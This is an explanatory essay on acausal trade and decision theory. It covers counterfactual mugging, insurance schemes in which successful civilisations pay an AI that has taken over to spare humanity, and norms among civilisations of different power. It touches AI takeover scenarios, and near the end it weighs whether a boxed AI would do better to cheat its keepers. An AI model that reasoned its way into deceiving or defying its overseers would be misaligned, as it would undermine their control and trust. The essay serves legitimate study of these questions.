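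A further objection involves "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is less than about a third. Once Omega has appeared, most people think No-mega is much less likely than that, but an updateless agent is supposed to choose her policy before she learns which of them exists. A civilisation considering the insurance policy would similarly have to ask whether anyone rewards civilisations for keeping everything.

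In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay either way ends up $9,900 better off, and someone who refuses gets nothing. This does little to support the insurance policy. An evidential decision theorist could pay here too, because her choice on heads is good evidence of what she would have done on tails. The payer also gets money back, whereas a civilisation that has already won gets nothing for its planets.

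### A fact that could not have been otherwise

Omega's coin could have landed heads, but a civilisation's chance of controlling its first powerful AI may depend mostly on facts of mathematics and computer science, which are the same everywhere. The thought experiment can cover this case if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests using the twentieth digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been odd. The digit is even whether one counts from the initial 3 (giving 4) or from after the decimal point (giving 6), so Omega doesn't pay in any branch. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should think odd and even equally likely, and would want to agree to the deal. Once she has looked it up, keeping the deal means paying $100 for the sake of a world that was never possible.

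Soares, who discussed this case with Greenblatt, says that nobody has a good account of how to be updateless about logical facts. He points out that an agent could cheat a naive predictor, so Omega has to do more than ask what she would say. She could work out the digit whenever Omega asks for money, and refuse if it shows that the request is real. She would agree if it shows that Omega is only imagining the request, because an imaginary payment takes nothing from her.

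Soares therefore prefers to think of Omega as paying for a decision that doesn't depend on the digit, even if the agent knows it. She should accept if Omega offers more than she could gain by using the digit. She can easily ignore a late digit of pi, which affects almost nothing else. But if the fact is closely tied to how well she reasons, Soares thinks she should usually refuse, because she needs that knowledge for everything she does.

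### The smoker and the insurance pool

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares denied that logical decision theory makes agents generous. Commenting on Matolcsi's proposal in 2024, he said he saw no reason in decision theory for successful aliens to rescue especially foolish ones. Greenblatt answered with the insurance argument that civilisations that didn't yet know how competent they were could all agree to set aside, say, a thousandth of their resources for those that turned out to be incompetent.

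Soares replied that the competent civilisations would think a little longer, work out that they were competent, and stay out of the agreement. Nobody joins a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. People may give him money, but as charity rather than insurance. Insurers call this problem adverse selection, in which the people who most want insurance are the ones most likely to claim.

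A small example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all civilisations are careful and survive 99% of the time, and the other half are reckless and survive 0.1% of the time. Each survivor contributes one unit to a pool for the ruined civilisations. If everyone shares a single pool, each ruined civilisation gets about 0.98 of a unit. If the two groups keep separate pools, each ruined careful civilisation gets 99 units and each ruined reckless one gets about a thousandth of a unit. A civilisation that knows it is careful therefore has no selfish reason to share a pool with the reckless ones.

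Greenblatt's answer was that everyone should join before finding out which side they will be on. The smoker could have joined at the age of ten, before his first cigarette. In a society of selfish people where each child had a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy, a child could promise a millionth of that fortune in return for very good health care if she never got the galaxy, and the insurers would make a large profit. Similarly, each civilisation might be able to think for a while and learn that its risk of an AI takeover is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. While it still puts the risk at 50%, it would prefer to make the agreement before thinking further.

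The example of the two pools supports him. The total payout is the same either way, but with separate pools, almost all of it goes to the few careful civilisations that fail. A civilisation that didn't know which kind it was would prefer the single pool. Greenblatt adds that people do something similar when they buy life insurance young. He thinks irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection explain why they don't insure themselves as children against having a low income.

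Greenblatt is right about what ignorant civilisations would want. But a civilisation that has already done its thinking is like someone who has already looked up the digit of pi, and Soares doesn't think it would give anything up.

### Void if one reads the small print

Soares expects strong civilisations to rescue some ruined ones. He imagines them searching through the points where their own history could have gone wrong, and trading with the AIs that took over in those cases. He doubts they would spend much on unrelated civilisations, because they would have better uses for an insurance budget.

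They could, for instance, recreate a civilisation that had died, instead of trading with an AI elsewhere so that it spares one. If a successful civilisation contains a few rebels who might launch an AI before it is ready, the civilisation could probably work out exactly what that AI would want and offer it a trade directly. Soares guesses that there are enough opportunities like these to use up the whole budget.

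He also says that a competent civilisation would have to decide whether to join the pool without using what it knows about its own competence, and without reasoning especially well. A sensible customer would be suspicious of a contract that became void if they read the small print or thought about it too hard. By Soares's rule for the digit of pi, the other members would have to offer more than the ability to think competently is worth, and he believes they can't.

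Another participant answered that the young civilisation wouldn't be the one deciding. If people succeed, a far more capable AI will make such trades on their behalf. It can reason as well as it likes, and needs to ignore only certain logical facts about how hard its creators' problem was. Those facts are more like a digit of pi, because they have little to do with how the AI thinks. This is a good reply to the point about small print, but it doesn't show that the AI would choose this trade over the others that Soares describes.

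Greenblatt denied that anyone had to trick a more competent civilisation into joining. He considered only civilisations that look about as competent to Soares as humanity does. He took Soares to put humanity's risk of takeover at about 85%, which should make Soares think it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of these civilisations would fall. Even in the worst tenth of cases, Greenblatt said, more than 0.1% should survive, and they could easily pay for the rest. Greenblatt himself was more hopeful. He put the risk of takeover at 35% and thought that about 30% of similar civilisations would survive even in the worst tenth of cases. He also pointed out that, on Soares's estimate, humanity has a 15% chance of being one of the civilisations that pay.

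### A millionth pledged for a trillionth

Soares then restated the argument in numbers. Suppose each civilisation pledges a millionth of its resources if it survives, and only one in a thousand does. That leaves a billionth of a universe for each ruined civilisation. If distance, transaction costs and the need to outbid other offers mean that the AI gives up only a thousandth of what the survivors give, the ruined civilisation gets a trillionth of its universe.

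The table applies the same pledge and the same factor of a thousand to other survival rates. As before, it takes a star system to be about 10⁻²⁴ of what an AI could reach, and the loss from a year's delay to be at least one part in five billion.

| Share of civilisations that survive | What each ruined civilisation gets | In star systems | Or the delay it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 2** | 10⁻⁹ of its universe | A thousand trillion | 5 years |
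| **1 in 1,000** | 10⁻¹² | A trillion | Just under 2 days |
| **1 in a million** | 10⁻¹⁵ | A billion | Under 3 minutes |
| **1 in 2⁷⁵** | About 3 × 10⁻³² | Far less than one | None |

A trillion star systems is far more than anyone needs to live on, so the insurance would be generous if the AI gave up only territory. But it would be almost useless if sparing people delayed the AI by a year.

The share of survivors affects how much the pool can give, but not whether the policy is worth adopting. If survivors are rare, each civilisation expects to receive less from the pool but is also less likely to have to contribute, and these effects cancel out when everyone faces the same odds. The policy is worth adopting if a civilisation values resources a thousand times more when it is ruined than when it has won, which it easily could if it would otherwise die, and if the amount it receives is enough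 to save anyone.

The most serious of Soares's three doubts was that nearly all the civilisations in the pool might fail together. Suppose each civilisation has a 15% chance of survival. If their fates are independent, about 15% of them will survive to contribute. But there may be a 15% chance that the problem is easy and everyone survives, and an 85% chance that it is too hard for any civilisation at this level. In that case, the pool has resources only when nobody needs them. An insurer whose customers all lived on one flood plain would have the same problem. Soares gave some weight to this possibility. Greenblatt also expected failures to be strongly correlated, but not so strongly that fewer than one in a thousand civilisations survived.

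Soares was also unsure whether others would make the AI better offers, and whether aliens would buy what people wanted. They might have the AI give every human complete freedom and a stock of wishes, which many people might not survive. He agreed that insurance might help a little, but expected it to matter much less than kind civilisations acting out of concern, or nearby aliens buying stored copies of human minds.

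Greenblatt accepted Soares's summary and agreed that kindness was more likely than trade to save people. As a wild guess, he put the chance that insurance would matter at 35% on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's, assuming kindness hadn't already achieved most of what insurance could. Neither had any evidence about other civilisations, so their disagreement comes from different guesses about how strongly failures are correlated.

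### Seventy-five coin tosses

The last row of the table comes from Soares's argument that a 20% chance of success is not the same as success in 20% of the branches that start from here. Someone may give humanity an even chance because she can't tell whether the problem is easy, so that people succeed in almost every branch, or hard, so that they fail in almost every branch. People don't survive in half the branches in either case. If they fail here, the problem was probably hard, so there are few survivors elsewhere to keep their side of the trade.

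Soares supposes that turning defeat into victory would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. People would then survive in 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors handed over everything they owned, they could hardly buy one star for each branch that had failed.

The 2⁻⁷⁵ is a share of branches, and it limits how much the survivors can offer, however well everyone predicts everyone else. The 10⁻²⁴ in Soares's argument about prediction is the probability the AI assigned to its keepers having read its mind correctly. The two figures look similar because both reflect how small a part of the universe a star is.

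Matolcsi replied that the future can't be so firmly settled, because quantum events affect who is born, and a war over Taiwan that stopped computer chip production might change the outcome. He also said that Soares's view didn't fit Soares's own career. If fifty years of chance events could change the odds by only 2⁻⁷⁵, one person's work could hardly change them more, and Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

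Greenblatt supposes that Soares is 35 and that his existence lowers the risk of takeover by only one part in ten billion. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born. So a little luck can change the odds of takeover by at least that much, which is trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even in the last ten years, a few such events could have changed the weather, kept Soares from falling ill, and given him an extra week of work, which Greenblatt estimates would have lowered the risk by about one part in ten trillion.

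Greenblatt partly acknowledges a gap in this argument. His figures are averages over everything that might be true about the problem. Soares can believe that his work matters a great deal if the outcome is close, and not at all if the problem is far too hard. The average could then be well above 2⁻⁷⁵ even though almost no branches survive if the problem is far too hard, which is when people would need the insurance.

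Soares also narrowed his claim. He agreed that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they started fifty years ago, because they could change who was born. He had meant the figure to apply to people who could already hear the AI's factories coming towards them. He guessed that it would take more than 75 events if the luck had to start today, but he hadn't thought about it much.

Going back to an earlier point of separation from our history increases the number of survivors but weakens their connection to the people who need help. Populations that separated from ours last year include the same individuals, but almost all of those populations may be dead. Survivors whose history separated from ours centuries ago may be more numerous, but they have many more failed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

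Soares argued that rescue by such distant relations would depend very little on our own willingness to trade. He compared us to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would have done the same if he were big and strong. The child deserves hardly any credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant rescuers but thought it failed for survivors who were genetic copies of people alive now, because their decision to trade would depend much more closely on ours.

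So 2⁻⁷⁵ is better read as an extreme case than as an estimate of humanity's position. But even if the share were one in ten billion, survivors who gave up everything could offer each failed branch only a ten-billionth of a universe, which would compensate an AI for at most about six months of delay. Greenblatt himself called this a poor position to trade from.

### Partners who turn out not to exist

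The participant who answered Soares's point about small print also questioned whether the share of surviving branches matters. An updateless agent can trade with partners who turn out not to exist, as long as they seemed likely enough to exist beforehand. The person who pays Omega does this, since she pays for the sake of a world where the coin landed the other way.

Suppose the AI that takes over is updateless. Before it considers how hard the problem was, it gives people a 15% chance of success. It adopts a policy of leaving its creators one planet if they fail, in return for ten planets if they succeed. It expects to lose 0.85 of a planet and gain 1.5, so the policy is worth adopting. After taking over, it may work out that people had no real chance of success in any branch. If it is updateless about that too, it still leaves them the planet, because its choice depends on the 15% estimate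 rather than on 2⁻⁷⁵.

The argument works only if both the AI that takes over and the people who might have won ignore facts they know. The participant wasn't sure how many such AIs would be updateless. Matolcsi had doubted this too, and proposed his simulations partly for AIs that weren't. Soares added that if the AI considered partners who don't exist, a great many more of them would compete for its attention. The participant nonetheless put the chance that some kind of insurance trade would save people to a substantial extent at about 30%, assuming that an AI takes over and nothing that takes fewer resources saves them. That seems high, given that both parties would have to follow a theory nobody has fully worked out.

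### Whether the winner will pay

Even if young civilisations all want the policy, it fails unless the winners carry it out. Matolcsi saw that he himself might not. At present he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice. If people win, then a million years later, with his friends all safe, he may wonder why he should give ten good planets to a machine. He wanted to make a commitment now that would bind him to hand them over.

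Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that he didn't see how people today could bind what they become after creating a superintelligence. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comics and action figures if he is ever rich, but ignores the vow as an adult.

Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep it if the child had asked for only one part in a hundred million. Wei Dai thought this would seem a larger sacrifice to the winners than it does to people now. Extra money matters less to a person the more they have, but a civilisation that values every planet equally would regret giving one up just as much however many it had.

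The AI doesn't need to be certain that the winners will honour the deal. Another commenter suggested that it might put the chance at one half, which would halve the value of whatever the survivors offer, so they would have to offer twice as much. A more cautious commenter advised people to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, because acausal trade might involve dangers, such as blackmail, that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi came to agree that people should make no strong promises until they know how to deal with these dangers.

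DiGiovanni objects to the policy itself. He says he cares only about the real world and isn't convinced by arguments for caring about worlds that don't exist. The usual case for paying Omega assumes that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time, and he sees no independent reason to accept this. If he knows the coin landed tails, paying would mean acting on preferences he doesn't have.

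Wei Dai found this puzzling. If there is only one real world and you care only about that world, your later self wants the same things as you and knows more, so there seems to be no reason to restrict its choices. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives. He had in mind Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a man is dying in the desert and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her there. In the desert he wants to be someone who will pay, but once he is safe in town he would do better to keep his money.

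DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes the hitchhiker's case from a counterfactual mugging that he hears about only after the coin has landed. The hitchhiker benefits from committing in the desert to pay, because the commitment causes the driver to expect payment. That gives him no reason to pay in the mugging. Agents who pay in such cases lose money, so DiGiovanni expects competition to work against them. The winners in the insurance scheme are in the same position, since nothing they do can cause the ruined to have expected anything. But the competitive pressure would be weak if the winners gave up only a millionth of their resources.

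Wei Dai no longer fully endorses the theory either, though he still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows. He says that if his later self pays, it will be because that self has thought about the question and decided that paying is right.

Soares thinks talk of commitments is a mistake. He would pay the driver even without having promised to, because when he imagines refusing at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert. Likewise, he expects a mature civilisation to prefer a set of branches in which the winners give up a little and everyone lives to a set in which nobody gives up anything and some die, because it wouldn't regard its own branch as the only real one. Greenblatt agreed, and said he spoke of commitments only because they are easier to explain. So both expect some winners to give up something to save others, and disagree mainly about whether those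 others would include strangers.

DiGiovanni could accept Soares's description of what such a civilisation wants and deny that winners must want it. A winner also has to decide how much to ignore. Christiano finds it obvious that he should follow something like updateless decision theory from now on, but he is unsure how far back to go. He could judge policies by what he knew just before he first met these arguments, or he could go back to a state in which he didn't know his own values or even basic arithmetic. A civilisation that goes back only to the day it learned it was safe has no reason to insure anyone, but one that goes back to a time when it might have been any civilisation has reason to insure even those that never had a chance.

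## Norms among many civilisations of different rank

A civilisation that knows it is the strongest in its own region may still not know how it compares with civilisations elsewhere. The foresters are a million years ahead of the masons, but the universe is nearly 14 billion years old, so another civilisation could be a billion years ahead of the foresters. The foresters may therefore have a selfish reason to spare the masons, whatever the masons can offer in return, because a stronger civilisation might treat the foresters as they have treated those weaker than themselves.

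### A ladder of ranks

Suppose civilisations form a ladder, and each can do what it likes to the one below. Let *E* be what a civilisation gains by exploiting the one below it, and *L* what it would lose if a stronger one exploited it in turn. Let *h* be how much more likely it is to suffer that loss if it has exploited others than if it has spared them. Sparing the weaker civilisation pays when

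*h* × *L* > *E*.

A stronger civilisation adds to *h* only if it exists, finds out how the foresters behaved and acts on what it finds. One that would exploit everybody, or nobody, gives the foresters no reason to behave well.

When the foresters can reach the masons, they get 1,100 forests by seizing everything, or ten fewer if they leave the masons one planet. Suppose a stronger civilisation would take all the foresters' forests if they left the masons nothing, and would otherwise leave the foresters alone. The foresters should then leave the one planet if *h* × 1,100 > 10, which means *h* must be just over 0.9%. Leaving the masons all hundred planets would lose the foresters 1,000 forests, so *h* would have to be about 91% to justify it. The ladder can therefore protect a small reserve at a much lower *h* than it needs to protect the masons' independence.

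It also matters how the stronger civilisation responds. If it leaves the foresters the same share of their property that they left the masons, sparing one planet in a hundred saves only a hundredth of the foresters' forests. The foresters should then spare that planet only if *h* is above about 48%.

If one civilisation is certain that nobody ranks above it, its *h* is zero, so it exploits the one below. If the one below can foresee this, it gains nothing by behaving well, so it exploits the next one down, and so on to the bottom. One civilisation's certainty can therefore end the norm for all of them, provided they all know where the ranking ends.

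Uncertainty about whether a stronger civilisation will arrive can stop the unravelling. Suppose each civilisation thinks there is a 90% chance that one will, and an even chance that the newcomer will be sure it is at the top and exploit everyone. Then *h* is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. At that value, the foresters will spare the masons' one planet if doing so protects everything the foresters own, but not if it protects only a hundredth of it.

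A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* notes that its argument will be less compelling to agents who have less to fear from others. A weaker civilisation is therefore in most danger from one that has explored everything it can reach and found no rival. The reviewer also asks who qualifies for protection as a weaker party. Humans may not be advanced enough to qualify. They are also the stronger party in relation to many creatures, including ants, and their treatment of animals may already have marked them as exploiters whom others are free to exploit.

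### A game played up the ladder

In one formal version of the argument, civilisations discover each other in order of strength. B finds a weaker civilisation, A. If B acts altruistically, both get 2, and if B acts selfishly, B gets 3 and A gets 0. Then a stronger civilisation, C, finds B and faces the same choice, and so on. A civilisation in the middle of the chain gets 4 in total if everyone is altruistic (2 from each encounter), but 3 if everyone is selfish (3 as the stronger party and 0 as the weaker).

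Under the proposed rule, a civilisation should treat a weaker one well if that one treated the civilisation below it well, and may exploit it otherwise. A, the weakest civilisation, has had nobody to exploit, so B, the next one up, should treat it well. The argument's proponent claims that this rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as long as each civilisation strongly expects a stronger one to come after it. This means that no civilisation could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, including points that the civilisations would never reach if they all followed the rule.

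The claim is only partly right. Let *f* be the chance that a stronger civilisation follows. A civilisation expects 2 + 2*f* if it spares a well-behaved one and gets 3 if it exploits it, so it should spare it if *f* is more than one half. But somebody also has to punish exploiters. Suppose B exploited A. If C exploits B in return, C gets 3, and D, which looks only at how C behaved, then exploits C. If C spares B, it expects 2 + 2*f*, which is again more than 3 if *f* is more than one half. So whenever civilisations have a reason to spare the well-behaved, they also have a reason to spare exploiters. B can foresee this and exploit A without being punished.

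The rule can be repaired if D excuses C for exploiting B when B had exploited A without cause. C then expects 3 + 2*f* from punishing B and only 2 + 2*f* from sparing it, so the punishment is credible. But D has to know what B did to A as well as what C did to B, so a civilisation high on the ladder needs a reliable history of everyone below it. If D learns of C's misconduct only with probability *o*, and otherwise treats C well, *f* × *o* has to exceed one half to deter C.

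Universal selfishness is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since kindness gains nothing if the next civilisation will be selfish anyway. The proponent, citing theories of reputation and learning, expects civilisations to move to the better equilibrium once enough of them change their behaviour. But a civilisation that has seen only exploitation will learn to expect more of it. A commenter ran a simulation with unequal power, death and a reputation for aggression, in which cooperative strategies generally outlasted aggressive ones. This is mildly encouraging, but an aggressor may never get a reputation if it leaves no witnesses.

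Everyone in this game eventually meets the civilisation above, so even a causal decision theorist could follow the repaired rule. In *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), Armstrong distinguishes playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy in the next room, whom the player will deal with afterwards, from playing against a copy in another universe, whom the player will never deal with. He calls only the second case "fully" acausal. A simple method he had devised for breaking up acausal trade works only in that case.

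If the foresters never meet anyone stronger, nobody can take their forests. A distant civilisation can only withhold the forests it would have planted for them. If it would have planted 500, the foresters should leave the masons one planet when *h* is above 2%. They should not leave all hundred at any value of *h*, because they would give up 1,000 forests to gain at most 500.

The distant civilisation also can't find out what the foresters did. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* says that parties to such a trade know only what they can deduce about each other from a general model of the universe. The distant civilisation can work out how civilisations in the foresters' position usually behave, but not that these particular foresters are cruel.

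### The oldest AI didn't know it was the oldest

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) suggests how the norm could survive even if somebody really is at the top. A newly awakened AI called 9-tsiak reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that an older one would have an unbeatable lead. Given a few thousand years, it could build weapons terrible enough to win some concessions. It decides to negotiate its surrender straight away by simulating the older AI.

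The simulated Older Brother says it is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, so even the oldest would have woken up believing it probably wasn't, and would have negotiated a surrender of its own. Older Brother proposes that whichever AI turns out stronger should protect the weaker one's values when this isn't too inconvenient. The two might adopt an average of their goals, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system.

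9-tsiak accepts, and Older Brother also asks it to spare any species that might one day build a superintelligence, and to hide from them all. Older Brother wants this because it will never exist if somebody wipes out the species that would have built it. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother answers that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't made this promise. In 2114 a man asks a sixty-year-old AI why no aliens ever colonised the Earth, and the AI says that it was responsible.

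The oldest AI follows the norm because it adopted it before learning its rank, as in the insurance bargain. If it reconsiders after learning that it is the oldest, the unravelling begins again. The norm also protects weak species only for the sake of the AIs they may build, so it does not protect a species that will never build one.

A reader suggested that existing AIs would do better to make peace with every AI they meet and conquer every species that hasn't built one yet. They would then have fewer competitors, and the AIs that might have objected would never exist. Older Brother's threat is supposed to prevent this, but carrying it out could be dangerous, because an AI that has conquered other species may be stronger than its punisher. Another reader noted that an AI that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it, so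 the bargain appeals mainly to AIs with diminishing returns to resources.

How much the weaker AI can demand also depends on military technology. If an attack using few resources can ruin most of a rival's star systems, the two sides can destroy each other and will bargain almost as equals. If the weaker AI can wreck only its own systems, the stronger AI is in a much better position and can probably extort resources from it. If neither can destroy resources quickly, the weaker AI can only use the resources it has until the stronger one arrives.

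Armstrong denies that the story describes acausal trade. 9-tsiak uses similar reasoning, but only to estimate how other AIs will react when it meets them. Armstrong does think 9-tsiak has joined an acausal network, whose members have agreed not to interfere with one another or with AIs that nobody has built yet. He compares this to a stronger kind of deal in which all possible agents agree, before any of them exists, to pursue one joint goal. He sees many problems with the stronger deal, including why an agent would accept it without gaining anything at the time.

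### Rules instead of bargains

Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that civilisations that can know each other only in general terms may do better with general rules. A civilisation should produce what distant civilisations as a whole value, so that many of them reward it at once, rather than focus on one imagined partner who might treat it badly. Civilisations can also settle on rules against harming bystanders and refuse to trade with those who break them. Each can expect the others to follow common rules, which helps keep those rules common.

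Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates, for trade in general, how much people can gain by funding what they all value. If each person spends her resources on something only she wants, she gets 1 unit of value, compared with 1,000 if they all fund something that everyone wants.

Common rules could be especially useful to the weaker side. Once the masons had worked out a common rule, they could follow it with every partner and would no longer need to study the foresters in particular. And if other civilisations reward the foresters for following a rule that protects the masons, the masons needn't reward them as well.

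Critch expects these rules to be mostly about boundaries, meaning approximate causal separations such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks civilisations are more likely to share the rule "get my consent before entering my home" than a rule about keeping up with fashion. On a larger scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting the Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves. A comment on *Acausal normalcy* argues that boundaries come before any goal that civilisations might share, because a union of civilisations could overthrow such a goal, and whether they would do so is a question about boundaries.

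He also expects civilisations to give one another time to discover the rules, and to avoid any rule against a species trying to survive, since most species that exist want to go on existing. He says moral philosophers have been doing roughly this kind of reasoning for a long time. But he doesn't claim the rules enforce themselves. People often break them, and he strongly suspects AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey them either.

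The reviewer of Critch's essay agrees that thinking about the whole population of traders is useful, but finds the emphasis on boundaries unproven because Critch has offered few convincing mathematical models of it. Human morality may also reflect accidents of life on Earth. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason no human could guess, and people would be breaking an important rule without knowing it.

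A rule that everyone accepts could still leave out the weak. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a 2026 essay, describes a game in which very different intelligent beings each try to give the moral verdict they expect the others to give. They know only the question and the general pressures of survival and growth that shape successful civilisations. They would presumably agree that stealing is bad. But a commenter on the essay replies that a civilisation happy to rob outsiders would split this into two questions, and would expect others to agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Similarly, the foresters could support a rule that civilisations at their level must respect each other's boundaries, while not counting the masons as a civilisation.

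### Whose norms count for more

A commenter on Critch's essay argues that the norms of powerful beings should carry more weight. A powerless being will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an all-powerful being that knows its position probably has no interest in cooperating. Most civilisations are somewhere in between. The strong have some reason to cooperate because they are uncertain of their rank, and because proud or honourable beings might punish exploiters even at a loss to themselves. But the commenter sees no reason why these pressures should exactly cancel the advantage of power, and suggests giving norms slightly less weight than would be proportional to their holders' power. The powerful would include our own ancestors, whose choices determined whether we would exist.

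This seems right as a prediction, because a rule that the strongest reject will be hard to enforce. It is weaker as an argument about what the rules ought to be. It is also bad for the masons, whose 20,000 planets in the earlier example are only a sixth of the total. They would have to rely on the foresters wanting protection from someone even stronger.

The strongest civilisations may be able to ignore the rules for another reason. In *Acausal trade: being unusual*, Armstrong points out that distant agents can't know that an unusual agent exists, so they do little for it and it has little reason to do anything for them. He imagines a population of humans who share one goal and choose one person to decide everything. By coincidence, that person reasons differently from the rest. Distant agents can't know this, so her refusal to trade doesn't change how they treat humanity.

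A top-ranked civilisation is unusual in this sense, and might claim the same exemption. But Armstrong adds that a community can't plan to use the loophole, because choosing such a person would then no longer be a coincidence. The same limit applies to civilisations. If every civilisation that reaches the top rank stops cooperating, distant partners can predict this without knowing which one it will be, and will give less to those that seem likely to get there.

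Armstrong lists other reasons a trading network might shrink. Agents may have incompatible goals, ideas of fairness or ways of deciding, and their makers may have designed them not to trade. In his room model, an agent with *n* partners gains *n*/2, so an agent that loses a tenth of its partners loses a tenth of its gain. It loses more if some actions serve several partners' goals at once. If all agents are unusual enough and want different enough things, there may be no trade at all. But he notes that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens anyway.

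### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation that contains us. He thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several independent ways. Its members may influence even regions they can't reach, by making what they do in their own regions depend on how they expect others to behave.

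Bostrom writes mainly about what the weak owe the strong. People have a selfish reason to respect cosmic norms if their own interests depend on it. They may also have a moral reason. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger who wants it closed may have a duty to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom therefore recommends humility and wants people to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen of the cosmos. He lists several ways votes on the norms might be distributed, including one for each person, one for each civilisation, or more for the powerful, and says people shouldn't insist on the one they find fairest.

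This does little to protect the masons unless the norms happen to favour them. Bostrom supposes that good citizens respect the interests of others, but he says some selfish reasons for following the norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty. A strong, better-informed civilisation may no longer have that uncertainty, and the ladder would then fail. He is more hopeful about civilisations whose wants are easy to satisfy. People would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, and anyone with that preference has good reason to support rules that guarantee everybody a little.

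*God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a sympathetic religious response, holds that it is incoherent to expect a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. Even if this is right, *h* stays at zero unless the superhuman beings care how the foresters treat the masons.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a more critical response from 2026, lists the assumptions Bostrom needs. Advanced civilisations must be rational, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Some of those preferences must bind others, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. The essay gives reasons to doubt each assumption. Many advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone, because they are hiding, indifferent, or waiting billions of years for the universe to cool so that they can compute more efficiently.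 The essay also distinguishes norms from domination, since a rule isn't a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort.

Its point about distance is a particular problem for the weaker side. Civilisations that meet at a frontier may be able to check only what happens there, not what happens deep inside each other's territory. If the foresters have surrounded the masons, neighbours who would punish cruelty may never learn of it.

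### Are there any punishers?

Soares replies to arguments of this kind that the punishers mostly don't exist. In the case of the boxed AI, he doubts that many advanced minds would object on principle to the AI cheating its keepers, or that they could offer it enough to outweigh half the reachable universe. He thinks the way to avoid exploitation is to stop cooperating unconditionally, rather than hope that the universe is full of minds who punish those who exploit unconditional cooperators. Advanced minds can follow that advice themselves, and if they are confident that they will never cooperate unconditionally, they have no selfish reason to support a rule protecting those who do.

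Punishers who could reach the AI might take everything it owned instead of only withholding trade. Even then, cheating would be the better choice unless the chance of losing everything was above one half.

This is a strong argument against getting half the universe, but it is weaker against a smaller request. Suppose trade with others is worth a thousandth of the universe to the AI, and it has a one in a million chance of losing this trade if it leaves its makers nothing. The expected loss is a billionth of the universe, or about a thousand trillion star systems, so the AI should leave its makers one star system. Soares could answer that even one in a million is far too high, or that other aliens would reward the AI for using that star system for something else.

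Astronomy could provide some evidence, since signs of an older civilisation would make it harder for anyone to believe they were at the top. Any computer gives off waste heat, so astronomers can at least put limits on how large a hidden civilisation could be. But silence is hard to interpret, because it fits both an empty universe and Alexander's story, in which everyone has promised to hide. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that, without evidence from the search for aliens, reasoning and simulation may never settle whether a host exists. Physics might also show whether attack is easier than defence over interstellar distances, and so how much of a threat the weak could pose.

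The essay also proposes testing whether AI language models converge on the same norms. In early tests, different families of models reached different positions, and most kept returning to human concerns even when given written principles that pointed elsewhere. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, which reports follow-up experiments, warns that there were few trials and that the models may have been matching patterns instead of reasoning. The models also learned from human writing, so even close agreement among them would be weak evidence about civilisations that have never had contact with humans.
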